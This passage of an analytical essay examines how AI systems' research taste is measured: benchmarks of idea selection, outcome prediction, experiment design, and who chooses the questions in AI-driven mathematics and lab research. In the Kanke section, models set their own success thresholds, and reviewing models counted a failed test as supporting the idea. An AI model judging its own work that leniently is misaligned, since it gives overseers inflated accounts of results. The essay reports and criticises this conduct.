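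To compare ideas, Zhong and colleagues used a language model to summarise each paper and proposal in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A language-model judge then compared each paper with the five most similar proposals, and a part counted as matched if at least one of the five shared it. Each part has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of human papers that share that part with a similar human paper, so rarer matches count for more. In machine learning systems, 28 per cent of the human papers share a problem with a similar paper, but only 4 per cent share an approach. The weights are about 1.8 and 4.6, so a matching approach counts two and a half times as much as a matching problem.

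Human papers also score low against each other by this measure, at only 11 to 14 per cent. The models' proposals averaged 18 per cent of the human level on ideas and 26 per cent on a similar comparison of the works they cited. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals raised the scores only slightly.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the directions a field is pursuing but rarely its concrete approaches. One of their examples concerns large networks that use only a few of their components at a time and lose time fetching them. The human researchers retrained the part that chooses components so that it would favour recently used ones. One model instead proposed leaving the network unchanged and predicting which components it would need next.

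This conclusion overstates the evidence that models find the right directions, because a "direction" is only a pair of broad labels for a task and a method. The 1,136 human papers on automated research covered 200 tasks. The same number of proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered only 36 tasks when the model chose its own topics, but 192 when the researchers assigned topics and let it read earlier proposals. The model's proposals matched the specific problems of only 1 to 3.5 per cent of the human papers, depending on the field and the set-up, whereas 19 to 28 per cent of the human papers shared a problem with another human paper.

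The models could choose their own concepts and problems, so IdeaTaste tests how they choose a vocabulary as well as how they select among candidates. A high score would show that a model's choices resemble a field's, but not that the field chose well.

Trehan and Chopra tested only how well models select a next step for a research project. They made 80 pairs of possible next steps for the projects in 19 machine learning papers. One step in each pair was the paper's own recommendation, and the other came from a similar paper. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, read about a project's goal and results and chose between the two steps. Each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the paper's own step both times. The models earned credit for 45 to 67.5 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 25 per cent expected from choosing at random.

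In another 15 to 36 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, the model picked the other step both times. Several models shared many of these departures, and in 24 of the 80 pairs at least four models departed from the authors' choice. Trehan and Chopra reworded the question in four ways, once by asking which step the original researchers would be more likely to choose. Between two thirds and four fifths of the departures persisted, depending on the wording. Models repeatedly preferred to scale up or generalise a result when the authors had recommended a new method or an application.

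A program could score well on this test without good judgment. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' step was closer in wording to the description of the project, so a program that always picked the step with the closer wording would have scored 80 per cent and beaten all eight models. In a small pilot, ten people chose the authors' step in 61 per cent of 95 answers. They saw each pair in only one order, so random choice would have given 50 per cent.

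### Why agreement can't reward better judgment

Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choices as objectively correct. If a test did, a model that made a better but unconventional choice would lose a point for it. Suppose that one of two questions really is better, that people pick it with probability h, and that a model picks it with probability m. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

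A = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m).

The test measures agreement with people, so it would rank a model that copies their judgements, mistakes included, above a model that is always right. If people are right 70 per cent of the time, the first model agrees with them 100 per cent of the time and the second only 70 per cent. Gangloff's measure has the same limitation because its standard is the set of theorems that mathematicians chose to highlight.

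The problem is worse for high scores than for low ones. As long as people are right more than half the time, A rises with m, so a model that agrees with them no more often than chance probably has poor judgment. But agreement can't show that a model's judgment is better than people's. Even the conclusion about low scores assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of people's, and it could fail if people shared a bias that the model lacked.

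Zhong and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking people to judge the proposals directly. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a matching idea in the other group, and the rest had none. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
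| Human papers with a matching proposal | 50.0 | 69.0 |
| Proposals with a matching paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| Human papers with no match | 49.0 | 72.4 |
| Proposals with no match | 37.9 | 46.6 |

Reviewers rated the unmatched proposals 11 points lower overall than the human papers and 26 points lower on expected success. If the proposals had been mostly good ideas that the field had overlooked, the two groups should have received similar ratings. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these proposals were weaker, not just unconventional.

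But the matched proposals also rated 11 points below the papers overall, and only about one point above the unmatched ones. Matching a human paper was therefore almost unrelated to an idea's overall rating, although it was related to whether reviewers expected the idea to work. The results for individual models showed a similar pattern. Llama 4 Scout had the most matches with human ideas but the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had very few matches and scored 46.9, close to the papers' average of 49.5. The comparison between models is rough because there were only 16 proposals from each.

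Reviewers identified 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-generated, though they also made this guess about 39 per cent of the human papers, so any prejudice against machines could have favoured the papers. The papers also had an advantage on expected success, because people usually publish ideas that they have already got to work. The review doesn't require a good proposal to resemble a published paper, but it still depends on the field's opinion. Averages over 48 unmatched proposals also don't rule out that a few of them were excellent.

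### Experts' ratings

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert ratings as the standard throughout. It covered AI safety, the study of how to reduce risks from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, then discussed their scores in pairs and could revise them.

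At first, researchers who compared two proposals for the same question agreed on the better one only 53 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only revised judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer for 77 per cent of these pairs. The 19 models they tested scored between 41 and 60 per cent, and only the best, Claude Fable 5, scored above the range that chance could easily explain.

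The 17-point gap between the experts and Fable 5 depends partly on how Baig and colleagues built the test. One researcher supplied the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs, and four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs that don't include those four proposals, the experts score about 70 per cent and Fable 5 scores 62 per cent. The researchers also rated quickly, as each had 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals alone before an hour of discussion. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that either the raters or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

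TASTE tests how well a model selects among proposals by a standard that the researchers set. A high score would show that the model could usefully stand in for these researchers when they choose between proposals, but not that their criteria were right. The researchers didn't fully agree on the criteria themselves. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements from the discussions. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 23 per cent, the two researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21 per cent came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease of completion. More evidence could settle the disagreements about facts, but those about weighting concern the standard itself.

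The models also seem to have applied a different standard from the experts. Baig and colleagues had five models pick the more important and the more novel proposal in each pair. The models' judgments of importance correlated closely with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but barely with the experts' (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the experts' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but only slightly with the models' own. The models could apparently recognise something the experts valued but gave it little weight.

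Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to. For the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised five models' accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. This bias is a problem when judging research questions, since a proposal is sometimes better because it abandons the original question.

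Approving too many proposals would be another serious fault in a filter. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 real research proposals, labelled for methodological soundness based on reviewers' judgments. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, summarises their finding as a strong bias towards approval.

### Predicting which idea will work

A test can score a model's predictions against experimental results, which don't depend on what people thought of the idea beforehand. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had models predict which of two methods would perform better on a set of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was too recent to be in the model's original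 training data.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a similar test from 11,488 pairs and used most of them to train a much smaller model. They asked about performance on one benchmark at a time. The table shows the share of correct predictions in both studies.

| Test | Untrained model | Trained system | Human experts |
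|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, all 1,585 pairs | About 50% | 77% | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs on language processing | Not reported | 64.4% | 48.9% |
| Wen and colleagues, 33 pairs with unpublished ideas | Not reported | 63.6% | Not tested |
| Mule and colleagues, 869 test pairs | 61.1% (GPT-5) | 77.1% | Not tested |

The human figure comes from majority votes among five specialists per pair. Counting only the specialist who turned out to be the most accurate on each topic raises it to 60 per cent. Wen and colleagues say that the models of the time that were not trained for the task, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing. This may understate the models' ability, because a prediction counted as wrong if it changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two ideas. Under that rule, random guesses would be right only 25 per cent of the time.

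The unpublished ideas best guard against a model having already seen the answer, because none of them had appeared online. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. But 63.6 per cent is only 21 correct predictions out of 33, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Each pair also compared a new idea with an existing baseline, so always picking the same side could beat 50 per cent if that side usually won.

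Language models without special training for this task have improved since then. The newest comparable evidence comes from *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026), which tested predictions against 2,653 real experiments. Each experiment changed something in a fixed starting recipe, such as the schedule for training a model, and measured the gain. Without special training, Claude Opus 5 predicted the gains in five settings, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. When the model was given records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77. If the predictions and results follow bell curves, these correlations correspond to putting about 68 and 79 per cent of pairs in the right order.

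Better predictions also led to better choices. When Claude Opus 5 had to pick three experiments out of 16, having the earlier records reduced its average loss from missing the best one by 58 per cent. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a similar predictor to a research agent, a program that carries out experiments by itself. The agent's average score on a set of machine learning tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could also run small pilot experiments.

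These studies test whether models can select among candidates, and there is now good evidence that they can. But the benchmark determines which candidate counts as better. A model could predict perfectly which of two methods will score higher on a benchmark that nobody has reason to care about, just as Graffiti could find the strongest bound on an invariant that nobody has reason to study.

### Designing the experiments as well

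In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested models that had to think of the experiments themselves. They wrote eight new machine learning tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding model ran the experiments so that the tested model's programming skill would matter less. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. Their best attempt at each task became the baseline.

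Jaffe and Sherburn scored the 20 models by how efficiently they used computing time. If a model reaches a score in 20 hours on a graphics processor and the best expert needs 40, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. This is strong evidence that a model can choose experiments better than specialists when it has a clear goal and quick feedback. TasteVal doesn't measure how well models pick interesting problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn also count as part of research taste, because they fixed the problem in advance.

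They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality and found that none had a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so we can learn little about machines from this result alone. Most of the experts' submissions combined known methods, as did most of those from the more efficient model runs.

Four of the tasks had a second version that comes closer to testing whether a model can set a standard. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to work out how to measure their own progress, although they were still trying to match a standard that someone else had set. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see the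 scoring method. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

### Letting the model choose the question

Kanke gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, more freedom. Each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments inspired by them. Each model worked both alone and as a team of several copies, proposing five experiments at a time and ranking them by how worthwhile they were. Separate models then attempted all 415 experiments, including the low-ranked ones, to find out what each would show.

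Two language-model judges first searched for earlier work, and three other language-model auditors judged the experiments after seeing the results. By their combined verdicts, 194 of the experiments were sound, valuable and new. In a later review, models judged that only 73 of these went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. About two thirds of all the experiments built on the original paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and 5 per cent opened a new direction. For one paper, all four larger models began with the same check of a mathematical argument, both alone and in teams.

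The models were less successful at ranking their own ideas. Their top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But Kanke found no good evidence that the top-ranked experiment was a better choice than the one the model had written down first (the difference was 3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −8 to 15). The models tended to write their most obvious experiments first and then rank them in much the same order.

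The auditors also tended to prefer obvious follow-ups, so some of the 38 per cent may reflect a preference that the models and auditors share. Tests of agreement with people have the same circularity, but here the opinions come from models. Two of the three auditors were models that Kanke was also testing. Running every experiment shows which ones worked, but it doesn't establish whether they were worth doing.

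Kanke's rankings also had no consequences, since all the experiments ran anyway. As a next step, Kanke suggests giving each model a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

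## Who chooses the questions in AI research systems

The models in Kanke's study could choose their own experiments, but only within limits that a person had set. Kanke picked the seven papers, left out work that needed large training runs, and allowed each experiment at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor. Readers can easily miss such limits in reports of what an AI system has achieved. They can find them by asking, as with Graffiti, who set the topic, the vocabulary and the standard of success, and how much output was never made public.

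### A question mathematicians had already posed

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speeds.

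People chose the question. The economist Gans (2026) points out in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that mathematicians had named it one of seven problems that deserved more attention, with a million dollars for each solution. Under Charles Fefferman's official description for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, a proof of any one of four statements counts as a solution. Two of the four allow an outside force. So the agents started with an exact target, chosen for its importance.

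The origin of the method is disputed. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names only OpenAI as an author but acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. People supplied much of the approach as well as the question if Buckmaster is right, whereas OpenAI's account would mean that its agents chose very well among possible approaches. Neither account involves an AI system deciding that fluid flow was worth working on.

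Readers also can't tell from one announced solution how many other problems a company's agents have tried. In the Korean news report *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), the mathematician Sang-il Oum worries about studies that run language models on a mass of problems and report the few they solved. He fears that such work will turn mathematics into a wasteland. The number of attempts also matters for judging taste in problems. If a company announced five solutions after trying six problems, somebody was good at picking ones within reach, but if it had tried 5,000, the picking contributed little.

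### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed it. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

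The declaration also says that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and that other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until, ideally, a student could read it in a textbook. An AI system can produce a solution without that insight, and without the discussion and simplification that used to follow. The list of famous problems was a good standard partly because people were solving them. An AI company that uses the list adopts mathematicians' choice of questions, but not necessarily their reasons for choosing them.

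The signatories make another point that bears on who will choose questions in future. Years of training, they write, have served to develop the ability to formulate new questions as well as to produce answers. If so, handing over the solving could make people worse at the choosing. The declaration gives no evidence for this, but Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, tells a story that supports it. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's last theorem and began by taking differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, then 12, 18 and 24, then 6 and 6. He found that nth powers always end in the constant n!, here 3! = 6. This got him no closer to Fermat, but he understood the topic far better when he met it later. (He warns that he has partly reconstructed the memory.)

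Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of aims. He argues that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others the reverse is true. He includes himself in the first group and doesn't want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, mathematicians have no single standard of worth that an AI system could learn from them, and many of them would agree with a company that cares most about solutions.

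Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two less sympathetic replies. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that AI-generated proofs may force mathematicians to confront what is worth understanding. He would regard it as a discovery in itself if celebrated problems turned out to be easy for machines. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities and journals have rewarded producing papers for decades. His complaint also applies to standards learned from data, because a model trained to predict what these institutions reward may learn to favor output.

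### Systems that propose and judge their own ideas

Wong and colleagues' system comes closer to choosing a question, because GPT Pro wrote the conjectures as well as scoring them. But Wong and colleagues first give it a description of a mathematical region. This description has up to four parts: an account of the area, existing evidence, known partial results, and an optional pool of candidate statements. The search favours regions with features such as stable numerical patterns that nobody has fully explained or a chain of weaker results leading towards a stronger one.

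These preferences are a theory of where great conjectures come from, based on the researchers' reading of the history of problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers also chose the three criteria on which GPT Pro scores each candidate. The model has far more freedom than Graffiti because it can choose both the objects and the form of the statement, but people still described the area and wrote the standard for judging candidates.

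In Kanke's study, the models set part of the standard. Before any experiment ran, the model that proposed it had to name a result that would count as success. For one paper, four of the proposals tested the same idea, that a model's own prediction errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Three used a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed. The fourth used a threshold of 8 points and failed. Yet the three reviewing models took all four results as support for the idea.

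The same thing happened on a larger scale. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set demanding success criteria and met them in 25 per cent of their sound experiments, compared with 52 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two GPT models also proposed about two thirds of the experiments that reviewers considered non-obvious extensions of the original paper. A laboratory that reported only its AI's success rate would have ranked these models in the wrong order for originality. Kanke could notice this because the study kept every experiment.

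The study required Kanke's experiments, so nobody had to decide that they were worth the time. Graffiti remains the clearest example of a machine posing questions that other people chose to pursue, since Chung, Griggs and Kleitman had no obligation to work on its conjectures. The comparison puts newer systems at a disadvantage, because Graffiti's conjectures had two decades to attract papers. Uptake by other researchers may also be a poorer test now than it was. Graffiti couldn't prove anything, so its questions remained open for others. A system that settles its own questions the same day leaves others only the new questions that its answers suggest.

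### What "led" means in Anthropic's 26 per cent

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes three things for laboratories to report, including the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic estimated that its own model, Claude, led 26 per cent of this work at the company in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

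IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind of task from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI working alone).

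"Led" means AL4. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) describes this level as one where a person supplies the high-level goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise, check and make the final decisions. In Anthropic's example, a data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the report and tells it to fix the pipeline. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and writes up what happened. None of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

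So leading did not include choosing the question. Claude's share could approach 100 per cent without any change in who chooses. If a project had 100 tasks, one of which was deciding to start it, and Claude led the other 99, a simple count would put its share at 99 per cent, though a person had chosen the project. Claude does make choices inside a task, such as which possible cause of a failure to check first, and these can require good judgment, but they are choices about how to reach a goal someone else has set.

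The figure also depends on where the rater draws the line between AL4 and AL3, the level at which AI collaborates. 吕 reports that Anthropic concedes this line is partly subjective. More than 90 per cent of the work was rated AL3 or above, which puts about 64 per cent at AL3 itself. If the rater had wrongly promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true AL4 share would be about 19 per cent. The rise since February is too large for this kind of error to explain unless the rater's habits also changed.

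Data on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, show a similar division of labour. Anthropic found that people make, on average, about 70 per cent of the planning decisions in a session but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Claude makes the other 30 per cent of the planning decisions, but only after a person has opened the session with a request.

The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's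 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot repeat the reasoning.

A laboratory can therefore speed up a good deal while people keep choosing the questions, as they still seem to do. Kanke cites a separate METR assessment of agents inside four leading laboratories, which turned up no sign that any of the four left research agendas or budgets to its agents.

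### Laboratories on research taste

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress with a career. A new employee carries out a task that someone else has specified, a more experienced one gets a goal and works out the approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. The essay reports strong results for Claude on the first two kinds of work but "large performance gaps" in choosing goals. It says humans have an advantage "for now" in research taste, which it takes to cover picking out important problems, telling reliable results from doubtful ones and knowing when to abandon an approach. 吕 identifies the same weakness, deciding what to do, in the automated "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September.

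The essay's best example of AI research is a project from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project had a floor, the weak supervisor's own score, and a ceiling, the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. Researchers measured progress as the share of the gap recovered:

share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a score of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, while the agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

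The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Similarly, Graffiti produced a bound that was exact for every stored graph but false for the next one. The agents did extremely well on the test they were given, but people had to find out how good a measure the test was.

Anthropic also ran a test closer to research taste. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better next step. The best model won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic says these percentages don't fairly compare models with people, because the test included only moments when the person was known to have chosen badly. They are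 useful for comparing models with each other. The researchers had already chosen the topic of each session, so the models were only proposing next steps within it.

The essay suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability", one that systems lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. But people can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, which gives a model many quick verdicts to learn from, while verdicts on research questions arrive slowly and may be wrong for years. Anthropic also allows for a less optimistic outcome, in which more computing and data can't produce a great researcher's judgment and some new idea is needed.

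Its other argument doesn't depend on taste at all. If choosing directions takes up only a single-digit percentage of research work, automating the rest would still speed research up a great deal. A standard formula shows how much. If people keep a fraction s of the work and AI does the rest k times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

For s = 5 per cent and k = 10, the speed-up is about 6.9. However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/s, or 20. The formula assumes that people need no more time to choose when ten times as many results come back, which seems doubtful. Anyone who has to read those results before deciding what to do next is in the same position as Fajtlowicz with the output of Forever.

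### How far the comparison with Graffiti holds

| Case | Who set the question | What the AI or program chose | Who set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | Fajtlowicz, through the invariants | Which inequalities to keep | Fajtlowicz |
| Navier–Stokes | Mathematicians | The route to a proof, though credit is disputed | Mathematicians |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Anthropic's researchers | Hypotheses and experiments | Anthropic's researchers |
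| Work Claude "led" | Anthropic's staff | Most steps towards a given goal | Anthropic's staff |
| Wong and colleagues | People described the area, and GPT Pro wrote the conjectures | Objects, relations and statements | People chose the criteria, and GPT Pro applied them |
| Kanke | Kanke chose the papers, and the models chose what to ask about them | Experiments and their order | Models set the bar for success, and other models judged value |

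The AI systems in the table choose far more than Graffiti did, but a person either set the question or limited where the system could look for one. Graffiti's invariants were in a separate program, where anyone could see that Fajtlowicz had picked them. In a modern system, the equivalent choices may be in a sentence of a prompt, a scoring rubric or a list of seven papers, and headlines about the result usually omit them. It is just as easy to lose track of what was discarded. Fajtlowicz numbered the conjectures he announced, and DeLaVina could rerun the old program to see what he had passed over, but nobody outside a company can rerun its unreleased model.

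The table records how people have used these AI systems, so it doesn't show that the systems can't choose questions. Laboratories may set the agenda themselves because someone has to answer for the budget, or because they think it unsafe to hand over, and either reason could explain METR's finding about the four laboratories. Anthropic's report of large gaps in choosing goals is better evidence of a weakness, but it describes the models of early 2026.

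Language models also lack one of Graffiti's clearest handicaps, which was that it relied on the user's list of invariants for any indication of what matters. A language model has learned from the writing of graph theorists, who often discuss the independence number but hardly ever perfect-square degrees, so it could object to a list of arbitrary invariants. It learned this from people, but graph theorists also learn what matters from other people. The more serious worry is that the model has learned only the most common opinions, which would be consistent with the narrow range of tasks in the proposals that Zhong and colleagues collected.

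A language model can also put a standard into words and change it, which Graffiti could not. There is less evidence that models do this well. Kanke's models set their own standards, but some of these were poor guides to whether the idea was right. In Tsoukalas and colleagues' experiment, a language model repeatedly rewrote the measure of interestingness, but a fixed textbook list determined which version was better. The comparison with Graffiti would fail on its most important point if a model rejected its own rule after seeing the output, as Fajtlowicz did, and then asked questions that other people judged to be better.

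Models can then pursue the questions they pose, whereas Graffiti only received other people's counterexamples. An agent that tries to prove its own conjecture may get nowhere, or may need a new concept that proves useful elsewhere, and it can reassess the question accordingly. Barkeshli and colleagues already expect AI systems to solve problems posed by people, and ask whether these systems can discover important structures on their own. One of their criteria is that a system should add its discoveries to what it knows and keep producing new ones in every round. AM would fail this criterion because it stopped producing good ideas after a few hundred concepts. A modern agent might meet it, but a system that judges its own discoveries could also spend a long time collecting results that only it rates as interesting.

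Poorly chosen questions do unusually little harm in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof cheaply. Suppose it costs c to settle a question and a fraction p of the questions are worth settling. Each worthwhile answer then costs c/p on average. If c is $10 and p is 1 per cent, that is $1,000, and doubling p saves only $500. If each question needs an experiment costing $100,000, doubling p saves $5 million. A conjecture generator can therefore be mediocre at choosing questions and make a great many attempts, as long as someone is willing to sort through the results, but a laboratory testing drugs or training large models can't.

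Empirical research has its own advantage, however, because a company can measure whether a change makes its model better at a task. Larson and Van Cleemput thought that mathematics had no such external criterion of value. Where a measure exists, agents can make a lot of progress without anything that deserves to be called taste, although somebody still has to decide that the task is worth getting better at. METR's estimate of a doubled pace comes from this kind of well-defined task.
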